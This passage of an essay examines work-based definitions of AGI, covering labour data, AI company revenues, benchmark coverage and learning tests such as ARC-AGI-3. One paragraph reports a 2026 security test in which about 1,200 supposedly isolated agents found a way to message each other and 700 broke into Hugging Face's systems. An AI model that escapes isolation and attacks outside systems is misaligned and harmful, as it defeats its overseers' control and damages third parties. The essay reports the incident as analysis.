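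Machines also make some tasks unnecessary. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, points out that new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did. Paralegals' official task list still includes keeping the law library up to date, but a firm that searches statutes online may have few books left to update. Testers would have to decide whether a machine gets credit for a task it has made unnecessary. If it has to be *able* to do the task, as Nilsson's test implies, somebody will have to build a robot that can shelve law books, even if firms no longer use them.

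A 2025 basket is probably the best target for claims about the next ten years or so, because most of today's jobs will presumably survive that long in some form. Researchers could add a newer basket every few years, as long as they kept reporting results on the old one. Current prices are more useful for measuring how much of people's income comes from work that machines haven't taken over. That matters a great deal to workers, but it is a poor measure of what machines can do.

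### Coordination as well as skill

Any list of tasks, fixed or not, treats them as separate. Brundage noted that people often provide several services at once, as when a waiter brings the food and chats with the customer. If one AI system is good at language and another at perception, that doesn't mean anyone can combine them into a system that does the waiter's job. Brundage also argued that a measure of economic progress in AI has to include demand. An AI system might beat people in almost every case but occasionally fail so badly that no company worried about lawsuits would use it.

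In *Organizing Intelligence* (31 October 2026), Google DeepMind economists Alex Imas and Andrew Koh and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg extend the problem from jobs to whole firms. They set out to explain when advances in AI will transform the economy, and why AI that matches experts on many tasks has changed it so little.

One model separates competence, which is skill at tasks such as coding, from coordination, which is the ability to work well with others. Competence raises output per worker in a firm of any size. Coordination determines how large a firm can grow before misunderstandings, meetings and conflicting incentives cancel the benefits of adding people.

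The main example from Imas and colleagues has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, a writer scores the reverse, and a coordinator scores 1 at both. Every product needs both skills, so they combine the scores with a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either score is low. A coder or writer working alone gets 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of coders and writers gets 5. A coordinator would come last in any test of individual skill and earn 0.70 alone, but she earns 2.41 in a team with six specialists because she makes them all more productive.

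Then they add AI that matches the average person at both competence and coordination, and that firms can copy at a cost of 1 each. All fourteen people keep their jobs, since a team of different specialists still outperforms a team of identical copies. But AI firms increase output and push down prices. Employment figures would not show the resulting fall in pay, which is 30% for specialists, from 4.15 to 2.90, and 46% for coordinators.

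Better coordination has more dramatic effects. In the example, the best size for a firm is

m = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c is the average coordination of its members. At 0.75, the level of the coders and writers, the best size is six. At 0.97 it is 57, and at 0.99 it is 174. Above 1 there is no best size, because output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows, and a single giant AI firm can take over a large market.

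In a version of their model where people won't work for a wage below 1, Imas and colleagues hold AI's coding and writing skills constant and raise only its coordination skill. When coordination passes about 0.85, AI firms become cheaper than human ones, and the number of employed specialists falls from twelve to zero. A test of individual tasks would have shown no change in the AI.

Imas and colleagues think current AI is well below the threshold of 1. They cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that output rises with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten agents would produce only three to five times as much as one. They add that this understates the value of teams, because teams can finish sooner.

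They also cite a July 2026 security test in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They count this as a failure of coordination because the agents didn't carry out their assigned tasks. But the 700 agents seem to have coordinated effectively in attacking one target, though nobody had given them that goal. The test seems to be better evidence that the agents were hard to control than that they couldn't cooperate.

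This objection applies only partly to work-based definitions. Employers pay people to manage and cooperate, so a complete list of paid work would include coordination, and OpenAI's word "systems" allows teams of agents to count. The objection is much stronger against the available tests, which mostly measure one machine on one task. Imas and colleagues suggest also measuring how output changes with the number of identical copies, with computing power per copy held constant. This measurement would be useful even if their model is wrong. They describe the equation behind the example as "a little 'ad hoc'", and the scenarios as consequences of their assumptions rather than forecasts, so the exact thresholds deserve little weight.

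### What US economic data can show

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that we cannot tell whether AI meets an economic definition of AGI without evidence that machines are replacing labour. In late 2026 such evidence was limited and mostly concerned people at the start of their careers. Imas and colleagues collect studies, mostly American, which found that junior employment in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 7.7% to 19% because employers were hiring fewer beginners. The studies also found that starting wages had dropped by 4.2%, while senior workers' employment and pay had held steady or risen.

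The effects on the whole economy were harder to see. In September, Korinek and colleagues described the labour-market effects as relatively muted, even though people were using AI much more. They put workers' share of US income at 60%. EconoTimes reported in November that the economist Jason Furman saw early signs of a small productivity gain from AI but considered the evidence debatable. He was more confident that spending on AI and rising share prices had supported demand. Building data centres can make an economy grow regardless of what the AI in them can do.

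Korinek and colleagues point out that data showing little effect from AI may mean that its effects are small, or that a very large change is just starting. AI makes GDP 1.6% higher by 2030 in their modest scenario and 32% higher in their extreme one, but almost all of the difference appears after 2027, so figures from 2026 can't distinguish the two.

Even if these figures changed clearly, it would be hard to tell from them whether AGI had been achieved. Productivity can rise because AI helps people work faster, even if no system is autonomous. Labour's share of income can move either way. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows that an expansion of AI lowers labour's share if AI and workers easily replace each other (σ above 1, here measured between workers and AI) and raises it if they don't. In that model, when σ is between 1 and about 3, workers' share falls while their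 wages rise.

Aguilera Briones therefore seems right about definitions that count only work already automated. But Nilsson's test counts work that could be automated, so testers could in principle reach a verdict before any employer replaced anyone. The labour market still provides some evidence about ability. If a cheap machine said to be capable of most jobs had been on sale for five years, steady employment and wages would be a good reason to doubt the claim, because many employers would presumably have bought a machine that capable. Steady employment and wages are a much weaker reason to doubt the same claim about a model released in September 2026.

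Anton Korinek, an economist at Anthropic, expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI improves and spreads, and how much it raises productivity, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Other economic shocks could hide the early signs. Imas (aleximas on Substack) expects AI to affect wages before employment, so the fall in starting pay may be an earlier sign than the unemployment rate.

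## How the definition steers money and research

Economists can't yet see much effect of AI on wages or productivity, but AI companies are already raising money on the prospect that machines will do people's jobs. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* described a pitch that put the company's potential market at nearly the annual GDP of the United States. Fortune (2026) explains that Anthropic could arrive at such a number by counting the value of all the human labour its models could in theory replace, in fields such as law, accounting and engineering. Alex Brunicki, an investor, told Fortune that the market for such products is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

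This is nearly the same calculation as S, the weighted share of paid work that machines can do, except that the answer stays in dollars. Applying a work-based definition of AGI therefore also gives an estimate of how much money there is to be made.

### The incentive argument

Some researchers consider this a strength of the definition. Suzanne Gildert and Geordie Rose (2023), in *Building and Testing a General Intelligence Embodied in a Humanoid Robot*, start from the claim that machines with human-level intelligence should be able to do most economically valuable work. They conclude that this "aligns a major economic incentive" with the scientific challenge of building a human-like mind. Gildert and Rose co-founded Sanctuary AI, which builds humanoid robots.

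The argument starts from the premise that people's pay is the largest market there is. A developer whose machine can do a small part of the work can earn a small part of that pay, long before the machine is finished. The developer spends the revenue on research, the improved machine does more work and brings in more revenue, and this continues until machines can do most paid work.

No earlier test of machine intelligence offered anything similar. A program that almost passes the Turing test has no obvious buyer, and the prize money from the Loebner competition was too small to fund a laboratory.

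### How large the market is

The International Labour Organization estimates that workers, including the self-employed, received about 52% of the world's income in 2024. With world output at roughly $120 trillion a year, that comes to about $60 trillion, and AI companies' revenue is a tiny fraction of that amount.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| World labour income | roughly $60 trillion a year |
| Anthropic's revenue, October 2026 | $81 billion a year |
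| OpenAI's revenue, August 2026 | $40 billion a year |
| Anthropic's funding round, May 2026 | $65 billion |
| Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments | $900.9 billion, mostly by 2045 |

The revenue figures are run rates, which project recent sales over a whole year. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees for the last 28 days by 13 and its monthly subscriptions by 12, so one good month raises the figure considerably (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). Its actual revenue from July to September was $17 billion, an annual rate of about $68 billion. The OpenAI figure comes from CNBC, as cited in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *太猛！Anthropic年化营收攀升至650亿美元* (2026). Together, the two companies' run rates equal about 0.2% of world labour income.

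The wages a machine could replace are also a poor guide to what its maker will earn. American paralegals earn about $22 billion a year. If machines did all their work at a tenth of the price, and law firms bought no more of it than before, the sellers would collect $2.2 billion and the firms or their clients would keep the rest. Even the top of Anthropic's own forecast range for 2028, about $200 billion, would be less than 1% of its claimed $30 trillion market, as The Next Web points out.

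The incentive argument doesn't depend on a company capturing most of the market, though. One per cent of world labour income would be $600 billion a year, which would pay for a great deal of research.

### Why narrow products may pay first

A developer with $5 million could build a program that reviews leases and start selling it within a year. A system that could learn any office job might cost billions and earn nothing for a long time. The lease program raises S very slightly, and the developer would naturally spend the profits on a program that reviews mortgages. The developer earns money at every step and may never build anything general.

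Nilsson had seen something similar happen. In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), he wrote that AI set out to build programs with people's general problem-solving abilities, then shifted towards "performance programs", each highly competent in one specialised area. Ten years later, when he proposed the employment test, he still argued for general, teachable machines over special-purpose ones. In his 2008 lecture, he listed fields that were using AI's tools, from genomics and medicine to aeronautics and business, and noted that little work was being done towards human-level AI.

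For decades, people paid for useful AI, but this spending did not make research more general. The incentive argument holds only if general systems are more profitable than narrow ones, as well as scientifically better.

Large language models have made this much more plausible for desk work, because a company can sell one model to lawyers, accountants and programmers, and users can adapt it themselves. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) studies agent skills, files of instructions that tell an AI agent how to do a particular task. It matches skills shared on GitHub, a code-sharing website, with the tasks in O\*NET. Most of the contributors were technically sophisticated early adopters, but the skills they shared covered nearly the full range of occupations. An agent may do a job badly even when it has instructions, so this is better evidence of what people want from a general model than of what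 it can do.

Nilsson also expected in 1995 that the next general programs would use specialised ones as tools, much as people do. Today's agents work this way when they open a spreadsheet or run a search, so a narrow program can be part of a general system rather than an alternative to it.

Physical work is different. A restaurant that wants clean plates can buy a machine that only washes dishes for much less than a robot with hands. In Sanctuary AI's *Building an Ecosystem Designed to Build a Human-Level AI*, Rose argues that robots without human-like hands can't do much, and that this is a key reason the market for robots is so much smaller than the market for labour. That gives robot makers a reason to build better hands, but doing so means years of expense before their robots can compete for most jobs.

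### Who pays before there is a product

Rose admits that customers won't pay for those years. "Market forces don't work in this case because the product doesn't exist yet", he writes. Without a product there is no demand for its parts, so suppliers have no reason to make them.

He calls his answer the "Sequoia strategy". In the early days of home computers, the investment firm Sequoia funded dozens of little-known companies that made the memory, keyboards and screens Apple and Atari needed. Sanctuary AI copied this by taking stakes in companies that made robot bodies and common-sense reasoning software, and by buying patents and other technology for robot hands.

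This is a serious concession, because it means revenue can't start the process. The size of the labour market may still attract investors, but their willingness to invest depends on what they believe about a machine that hasn't been built. Governments paid for much of the early research. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Academies' history of government support for computing, observes that controversy over AI affected both its funding and the aims of many research programmes.

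Language models followed the same order. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. The incentive argument therefore explains how research continues more convincingly than how it begins.

### Whether sales now pay for research

Anthropic provides the best evidence that sales can replace investors as a source of funding. About 85% of its revenue comes from business customers, according to the investment firm InterCapital, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits its lead over competitors largely to its early focus on them. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* reports that its revenue run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. The run rate reached $81 billion in October.

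Those sales seem to cover the company's research. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million from April to June and an operating loss of $567 million from July to September, for a combined operating profit of about $0.4 billion on $28.5 billion of revenue. Ehsan also reports a net loss of $23.3 billion for the later quarter, but $21.9 billion of that was a non-cash charge for changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document the company filed before selling shares to the public, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It had therefore used about $10 billion of its investors' money, while customers paid it $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

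The next few years depend more on investors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for computing, is due within twelve months. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the July to September rate. Some contracts require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity. Sales will have to keep growing to cover these commitments, and the company warns that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply. In the meantime, the $30 trillion market helps justify the spending.

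Amazon and Alphabet own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so part of what they invest comes back to them as cloud revenue. Ehsan points out that this makes it hard to tell how much of the cloud demand would exist without the investment. This is a better reason to doubt Amazon's and Alphabet's cloud figures than Anthropic's revenue, which comes from its own customers.

OpenAI fits the argument less well. InterCapital describes OpenAI's revenue as coming mostly from consumers, many of whom presumably want help with homework, recipes or personal problems. A company can evidently pay for research into general models without replacing much paid work.

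The money may also not go toward automating occupations one by one. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", or getting AI to do the research that improves AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. AI researchers earn a tiny share of the world's pay, but Anthropic cares about their work because a machine that could do it might then learn everyone else's. Unlike a seller of lease-review software, Anthropic therefore has a reason to build general systems.

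### Which work gets the attention

If money alone guided developers, they would divide their effort among kinds of work roughly in proportion to total pay. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) checked whether they do. They collected 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, and had an AI model match a sample of the tasks to O\*NET's groups of occupations. Human reviewers agreed with about 90% of the matches they checked. Wang and colleagues then compared the number of tasks in each group with the number of people who work in it and their total pay.

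Benchmark tasks were overwhelmingly in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment, and mainly involved programming. Several other fields where people work mostly on computers got very little attention.

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

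Management is the clearest example of neglected work, because it is highly digital and managers together earn a great deal. Low-paid work such as personal care also got little attention, so pay alone doesn't explain what developers chose to test. The benchmarks mostly covered finding information and working with computers, with little on dealing with other people, which is part of nearly every job.

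Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to convenience. A programming task is easy to write down, and a computer can check the answer by running the code. Judging how well a manager handled a dispute between two employees takes longer.

A count of benchmark tasks measures effort imperfectly. This one includes only 9 tasks from the Remote Labor Index, which has 240 projects, and omits the private tests and training exercises that companies build for themselves. But Mercor's separate map of 29 tests also showed far better coverage of computing than of healthcare, so the concentration on software is probably real.

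There is also a good reason for some of the focus on programming. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people use software in almost every field, so a machine that programs well may help with accounting or engineering too. The same reasoning supports Anthropic's interest in automating AI research. Even so, law probably deserves more than 0.3% of the effort.

These results suggest that the definition has steered research less than both its supporters and its critics assume. A developer who took "most economically valuable work" literally would spend less time on programming and more on management, law and care. GDPval's designers chose occupations by total wages. Wang and colleagues found that the benchmark covered a wider range of work than almost any other in the collection, despite having only 220 public tasks.

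### Training to the test

When people are rewarded for improving a measure, it often stops measuring what it did before, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A school judged on exam results, for example, may teach its pupils to pass exams. AI developers face a similar problem because benchmarks influence both how they evaluate agents and which tasks they train them on.

In reinforcement learning, a common training method, an agent attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. Tasks that a computer can grade are therefore useful for both training and testing. An agent could improve greatly at these tasks while learning little about the rest of a job.

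Suppose the available tests cover 10% of paid work, and training raises a machine's success rate on that work from 40% to 80%. If its other abilities stay the same, the published score rises by 40 percentage points, but S rises by only 4. Investors who see the score could easily conclude that the machine has become twice as useful to the whole economy. This can happen without cheating, for example if the developer trained only on new tasks that resemble those in the test.

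A work-based definition has some protection against this because its tests can consist of the work itself, such as completing a client's tax return, whereas an exam only indicates what a pupil knows. A machine trained specifically to prepare tax returns really can prepare them, so training to the test does little harm if the test is the whole job. The harm comes from letting a small, easily graded sample stand for the rest. Drawing a fresh random sample of all paid work for each round of testing would make it much harder to raise the score without raising S.

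### The Turing Trap

Proponents of the incentive argument welcome the market's rewards for building machines that do people's work, but the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson worries about these rewards. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he quotes Nilsson's article on the employment test and argues that researchers, managers and governments already have too much reason to automate existing work and too little reason to help people do new things.

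In Brynjolfsson's trap, people without power have no way to improve their position. If a machine can do a worker's job, the employer can manage without the worker, who loses bargaining power and with it pay and influence. Income shifts to the people who own the machines, and political power tends to follow. A government could still share out the gains, but the people who depended on those payments would have little power to stop someone from cutting them.

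By contrast, a machine that extends what people can do makes their labour more valuable. An employer will pay far more for a labourer with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. Jet engines let each pilot carry many more passengers, but people then flew so much more that airlines employed more pilots. Brynjolfsson thinks this kind of technology has mattered more than the kind that replaces workers for most of the past two centuries, though he adds that this may not continue.

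He gives each group its own reason to prefer automation. Researchers like to copy human skills because people have already shown that the task is possible. Managers see labour as the largest item in almost every company's budget, and replacing a person with a machine takes less thought than redesigning the business. US law also taxes income from capital at lower rates than wages. In 2021, the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

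To show the limits of automating existing jobs, Brynjolfsson imagines that the mythical inventor Daedalus built machines to do all the work of ancient Greece, from herding sheep to bleeding the sick. S would be 100% for a fixed basket of that period's work, but the Greeks would still have no antibiotics or electric light. He notes that about 60% of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940.

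The example is less convincing for today's jobs. Daedalus's machines could only repeat what shepherds and potters did, but today's workers include chemists, engineers and product designers, whose work is to invent. Machines that could do those jobs would presumably invent a lot. Brynjolfsson's point about bargaining power doesn't depend on the example, and it would become more pressing if machines did the inventing too.

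The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo make a related complaint about what they call "so-so" technologies. These are good enough for companies to adopt but hardly more productive than the workers they displace. Self-service checkouts are a standard example.

Suppose a cashier costs a supermarket $20 an hour and a checkout machine costs $19. Replacing the cashier with the machine saves the supermarket $1 an hour. A machine that cost $2 would displace the same cashier but save $18 an hour. The supermarket or its customers could spend that money on other things, and some of that spending would create work elsewhere. Both machines count equally toward S, which measures the work a machine can do and not how much anyone gains from it.

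Taxes can make things worse. If $4 of the cashier's $20 an hour goes to the government and an untaxed machine costs $18 an hour, the supermarket saves $2 by switching but the government loses $4. Together they are $2 an hour worse off, before counting what the cashier loses.

None of this shows that the definition itself causes the harm. A supermarket buys self-checkout machines to cut its costs, regardless of how OpenAI's Charter defines AGI. The definition probably matters more in AI laboratories, where researchers use it to judge which achievements count, and in pitches to investors.

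### When one system both replaces and assists

It is also hard to build AI that only assists. A law firm could use the same contract-drafting model to replace a paralegal or to take on more clients while keeping her. Wang and colleagues similarly note that an agent may fully automate a small task, such as writing a standard sorting program, while only helping with a larger one, such as preparing a lecture on algorithms. Early employment data are consistent with this, since the same AI seems to have reduced the hiring of beginners without hurting senior staff.

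Brynjolfsson concedes in a note that the distinction, though clear in theory, "can be trickier in practice". He therefore prefers broad measures, such as fairer taxes and support for training, to rules about which technologies companies may build. This makes his essay more useful to policymakers than to researchers choosing what to work on.

Researchers still have some choice, and how they measure progress affects what they choose. In the GDPval estimates, a professional who used GPT-5 spent 109 minutes reviewing its work on an average task, and the work was good enough 39% of the time. Halving the review time, perhaps by having the model show where each figure came from, would save about 55 minutes per task. Raising the success rate to about 52% would save the same amount, but only this second improvement would raise GPT-5's score. Reporting the total time alongside the score would give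 developers credit for both.

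## Whether doing the work shows intelligence

Nilsson proposed the employment test as a measure of human-level intelligence, and OpenAI uses the Charter definition to explain what artificial general *intelligence* is. Both assume that a machine that can do the work must be intelligent. Whether this is true doesn't matter to a law firm that only wants to save an hour on a contract, but it does matter for a definition of intelligence. Critics have given several quite different reasons for doubting the assumption, and some are much better than others.

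### Intelligence without a job

A ten-year-old couldn't do most of the jobs on Nilsson's list, a retired surgeon no longer earns money by operating, and a crow that bends a wire to reach food does no paid work. All three are intelligent, so intelligence can't simply be the ability to earn a wage.

Psychologists' definitions don't mention wages either. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, collected half a dozen, which describe learning from experience, adapting to new situations and solving new problems. From these they drew their own definition, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wanted a measure that would work for a monkey or a machine as well as a person, and wrote it as

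Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, anything from noughts and crosses to a large, complex world. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment with a 10-bit description gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description gets about one in a million.

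Like S, the weighted share of paid work, Legg and Hutter's measure multiplies success at each item by a weight and adds up the results. S weights items by pay, but their measure weights them by simplicity, so it can give a score to a crow, which does no paid work. However, nobody can calculate the score exactly, because the weights depend on the shortest description of each environment, and no procedure can find that for every environment.

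Defenders of a work-based definition can accept most of this. Nilsson was describing *human-level* intelligence, so the crow isn't a counterexample. He also counted what a machine could do, so the surgeon's retirement wouldn't matter. The child is a harder case. A machine with the mind of a bright ten-year-old would be an extraordinary achievement and could presumably learn many jobs, but it would do very badly on the employment test until someone trained it. Nilsson wanted researchers to build machines that people could teach.

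A low score is therefore weak evidence that a machine lacks intelligence, at least if nobody has tried to teach it. This doesn't help much in assessing claims that AGI has arrived, because they depend on inferring intelligence from doing the work.

### A bundle of narrow programs

Muehlhauser described a possible counterexample to that inference in the same MIRI essay in which he favoured the employment test. He imagined a team combining many of the best narrow AI programs into one system, which he called a "Kludge AI". It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most.

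He pointed out that this is also true of individual people. The Kludge AI might even show a statistical pattern that psychologists associate with general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and giving the Kludge AI more hardware would likewise improve many of its abilities at once. But it wouldn't necessarily be able to solve a new kind of problem, or apply what it had learned in one field to another, so Muehlhauser didn't count it as generally intelligent.

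As he described it, the Kludge AI would fail the employment test, because it would be terrible at most tasks. But suppose its developers added a program for each of the 18,838 tasks in O\*NET, built robots for the physical ones, and wrote another program to send each assignment to the right program or robot. S would then be 100%. The Charter definition refers to "systems", so it wouldn't rule out this bundle.

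A similar question about who gets the credit arose in practice when OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of GPT-6 Astra's release. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. AGI Society warns against treating abilities spread over several systems as abilities of Astra. This is right when judging whether Astra is AGI, but under the Charter's wording OpenAI could count both models together.

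The enlarged bundle would fail at tasks that changed. If 5% of tasks changed enough each year that the old program no longer worked, and nobody updated the bundle, it could do about 60% of the work after ten years and slightly less than half after fourteen. A paralegal would have learned the new court rules and filing software over the same period. The bundle would keep its score if programmers updated it every year, but the programmers would be doing the learning.

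Testers could detect this by retesting the same machine after the work had changed. They would give it the manuals and advice that a human employee would get, but would not let its developers modify it. A fixed list of work makes the problem worse, because a bundle built for a 2025 list could pass forever without learning anything. Researchers should freeze the list to measure automation but let it change if they want evidence of intelligence.

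### Skill that developers can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made a more general version of this objection. He argued that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a task by giving it enough training data or building in enough knowledge about the task. The system's score may then reflect how much effort the developers put in, and be a poor guide to how well it would handle anything else.

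People naturally infer intelligence from skill because the inference usually works for humans. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, using abilities that would help with many other things. A chess program might play well without these abilities. Chollet concludes that no task demonstrates intelligence by itself, unless the task is to learn a broad range of new skills.

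This also explains a pattern that the writer Pamela McCorduck described. Whenever a machine mastered something difficult, critics said that it wasn't really thinking. On Chollet's account they had a point, even if they seemed to be changing their standard each time. The researchers used intelligence to create the chess program, and it would be a mistake to attribute that intelligence to the program.

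Chollet's alternative is to measure skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much skill a system gains from what it starts with and what it experiences. In simplified form, his measure is

intelligence = average over tasks of w × G / (P + E)

where w is the value placed on the skill the system reaches, G is how far the task departs from anything the system was prepared for, P is the relevant knowledge it started with, and E is its experience of the task.

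Suppose two machines review contracts equally well, but one learned from 100 contracts and the other from a million. Both add the same amount to S. If they started with equally little knowledge and faced equally unfamiliar contracts, the first would have learned about 10,000 times as efficiently.

The law firm probably wouldn't care which machine it bought, and Chollet accepts this. He calls skill a perfectly appropriate measure when the only goal is to do the task as specified. Skill becomes a bad measure when the machine has to handle situations its makers didn't plan for.

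Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, also emphasizes learning. According to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Bach argues that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn much better. That is a very high standard. Evolution gave people a great deal of useful structure before they read anything, which is why Chollet counts starting knowledge as well as experience.

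Intelligence may also involve more than efficient learning. A mathematician might learn slowly but eventually solve problems that nobody else can. Her long training would count against her on Chollet's measure, yet most people would call her highly intelligent. His argument shows that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence in an unfamiliar kind of machine, but not that skill is irrelevant.

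### Whether changing work requires learning

A defender of the work-based definition can reply that paid work is too varied for anyone to give a machine all the skills in advance. Richard Friedberg, an early AI researcher whom Chollet quotes, wrote in 1958 that to build a machine that could practise a profession, people would have to either understand the profession exactly enough to specify every step or build a machine that didn't need such instructions.

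Nobody has managed to cover most professions with separate programs for each task. A paralegal meets new clients with unfamiliar problems every week, and no two sets of documents are quite alike. A developer trying to handle all of this with separate programs would probably find it cheaper to build one machine that learns. On this functional reply, doing most paid work would be good evidence of intelligence because, in practice, only an intelligent system could do it.

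Ben Goertzel's *Generative AI vs. AGI* contains an objection to this. He described the language models of 2023 as "closed-scope" systems, limited to the kinds of task that people had already written about on the internet. That scope is much broader than any one person's knowledge, so the models look general. But a century ago people didn't know how to do many of those tasks, and had to work out how. In any given year, most paid work is of a kind that somebody has already done and described, so a closed-scope system might do much of it.

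Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, takes nearly the opposite view. He told Musser that AGI arrived with the first language models, because learning to predict text required them to learn so much about the world that they could do things nobody had trained them for. The Navier–Stokes proof is also hard to fit into a strict version of Goertzel's account, since nobody had written the answer down. Goertzel's description may have been fair to the models of 2023 and still be a poor guide to those of late 2026.

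Test results offer some evidence about the functional reply. In early 2026, GPT-5.4 matched or beat experienced professionals in 83% of GDPval comparisons. Frontier models scored less than 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning unfamiliar games without instructions, when the nonprofit ARC Prize released it in March. So models of that generation could produce excellent samples of professional work but were almost unable to learn a simple new game.

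This counts against the reply for short tasks, where the request already contains nearly everything the machine needs. It counts less against the reply for whole jobs, because models of the same period did badly on long freelance projects. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* says the games test novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, and that real tasks demand the same of an agent. If that is right, machines should improve at the games and at real tasks together.

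### Learning unfamiliar games

Chollet designed the ARC tests to measure skill acquisition. ARC Prize, which runs them, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid and some controls, and has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning, and how to win. Before releasing it, ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game. For each level, it recorded the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it.

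Scores rose quickly in 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, both from July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the software around it.

In the standard setup, every model gets the same minimal software and can carry forward only the notes it writes. The 99.9% score came from a "provider adapter", which uses OpenAI's own methods to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats this as a reason to distrust the 99.9% score.

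The higher score seems a fair measure of what OpenAI's product can do. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing an AI system together with its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often can't separate the two. They admit that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. But the adapter gives Astra its own earlier reasoning rather than someone else's answers, which is closer to letting a person keep their memory.

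With the adapter, Astra scored above 96% at every reasoning-effort setting, including none. In the standard setup, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. This suggests that Astra lost most of its points in the standard setup because it lost track of what it had worked out, not because the games were too difficult.

With the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage in efficiency even after machines learned to finish the games. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he predicted, and he brought forward his forecast for AGI.

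By late November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, apparently using their makers' adapters. Zvi Mowshowitz's November posts give lower scores in the standard setup, 79% for Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The models that now do the most paid work can therefore also learn new games about as efficiently as people, which removes one common reason for saying that they only have skills their developers gave them. But counting actions measures only the experience a model gains during the game. Chollet's formula also includes relevant knowledge the model had beforehand, and a model trained on much of the internet has a great deal of it. ARC Prize tries to limit this advantage by building the games from very basic concepts, such as objects and their movement.

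ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) correctly predicted that the model would still have plenty of problems with open-ended real tasks. Astra completed only about a fifth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so learning games better than the typical person was not enough to do most freelance work. GPT-5.4 had already done well on professional tasks without learning games. The two abilities are less closely related than either Chollet's followers or defenders of the functional reply might have hoped.

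### When a licence changes the verdict

Aguilera Briones objects that "economic value is not a cognitive property". A machine can replace a worker because it is cheap and easy to copy, even if it thinks nothing like the worker. It could also match people at something nobody pays for, and that ability would not count under the definition.

Suppose a machine can draft wills as well as a lawyer, but the law allows only lawyers to do it. The government then changes the law, and thousands of people start using the machine. If the definition counts only work that machines have already taken over, the machine is now closer to AGI, even though its abilities haven't changed. A price change can have a similar effect by changing the weight given to each task, as it did when contract drafting became cheaper and made up a smaller share of clients' spending.

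Defenders can avoid both problems by choosing a better version of the definition. Nilsson counted work that machines could do, so a licence would not affect his score. Using a fixed basket of work would stop later price changes from affecting the weights.

However, a fixed basket still takes its weights from the labour market of a particular year. The same machine might do 52% of the work at 2025 wages and 48% at 2015 wages, and it would be strange to call it human-level in one case but not the other. This objection weakens as machines improve beyond the threshold, because a machine that could do 95% of the work in every field would pass on almost any set of wages.

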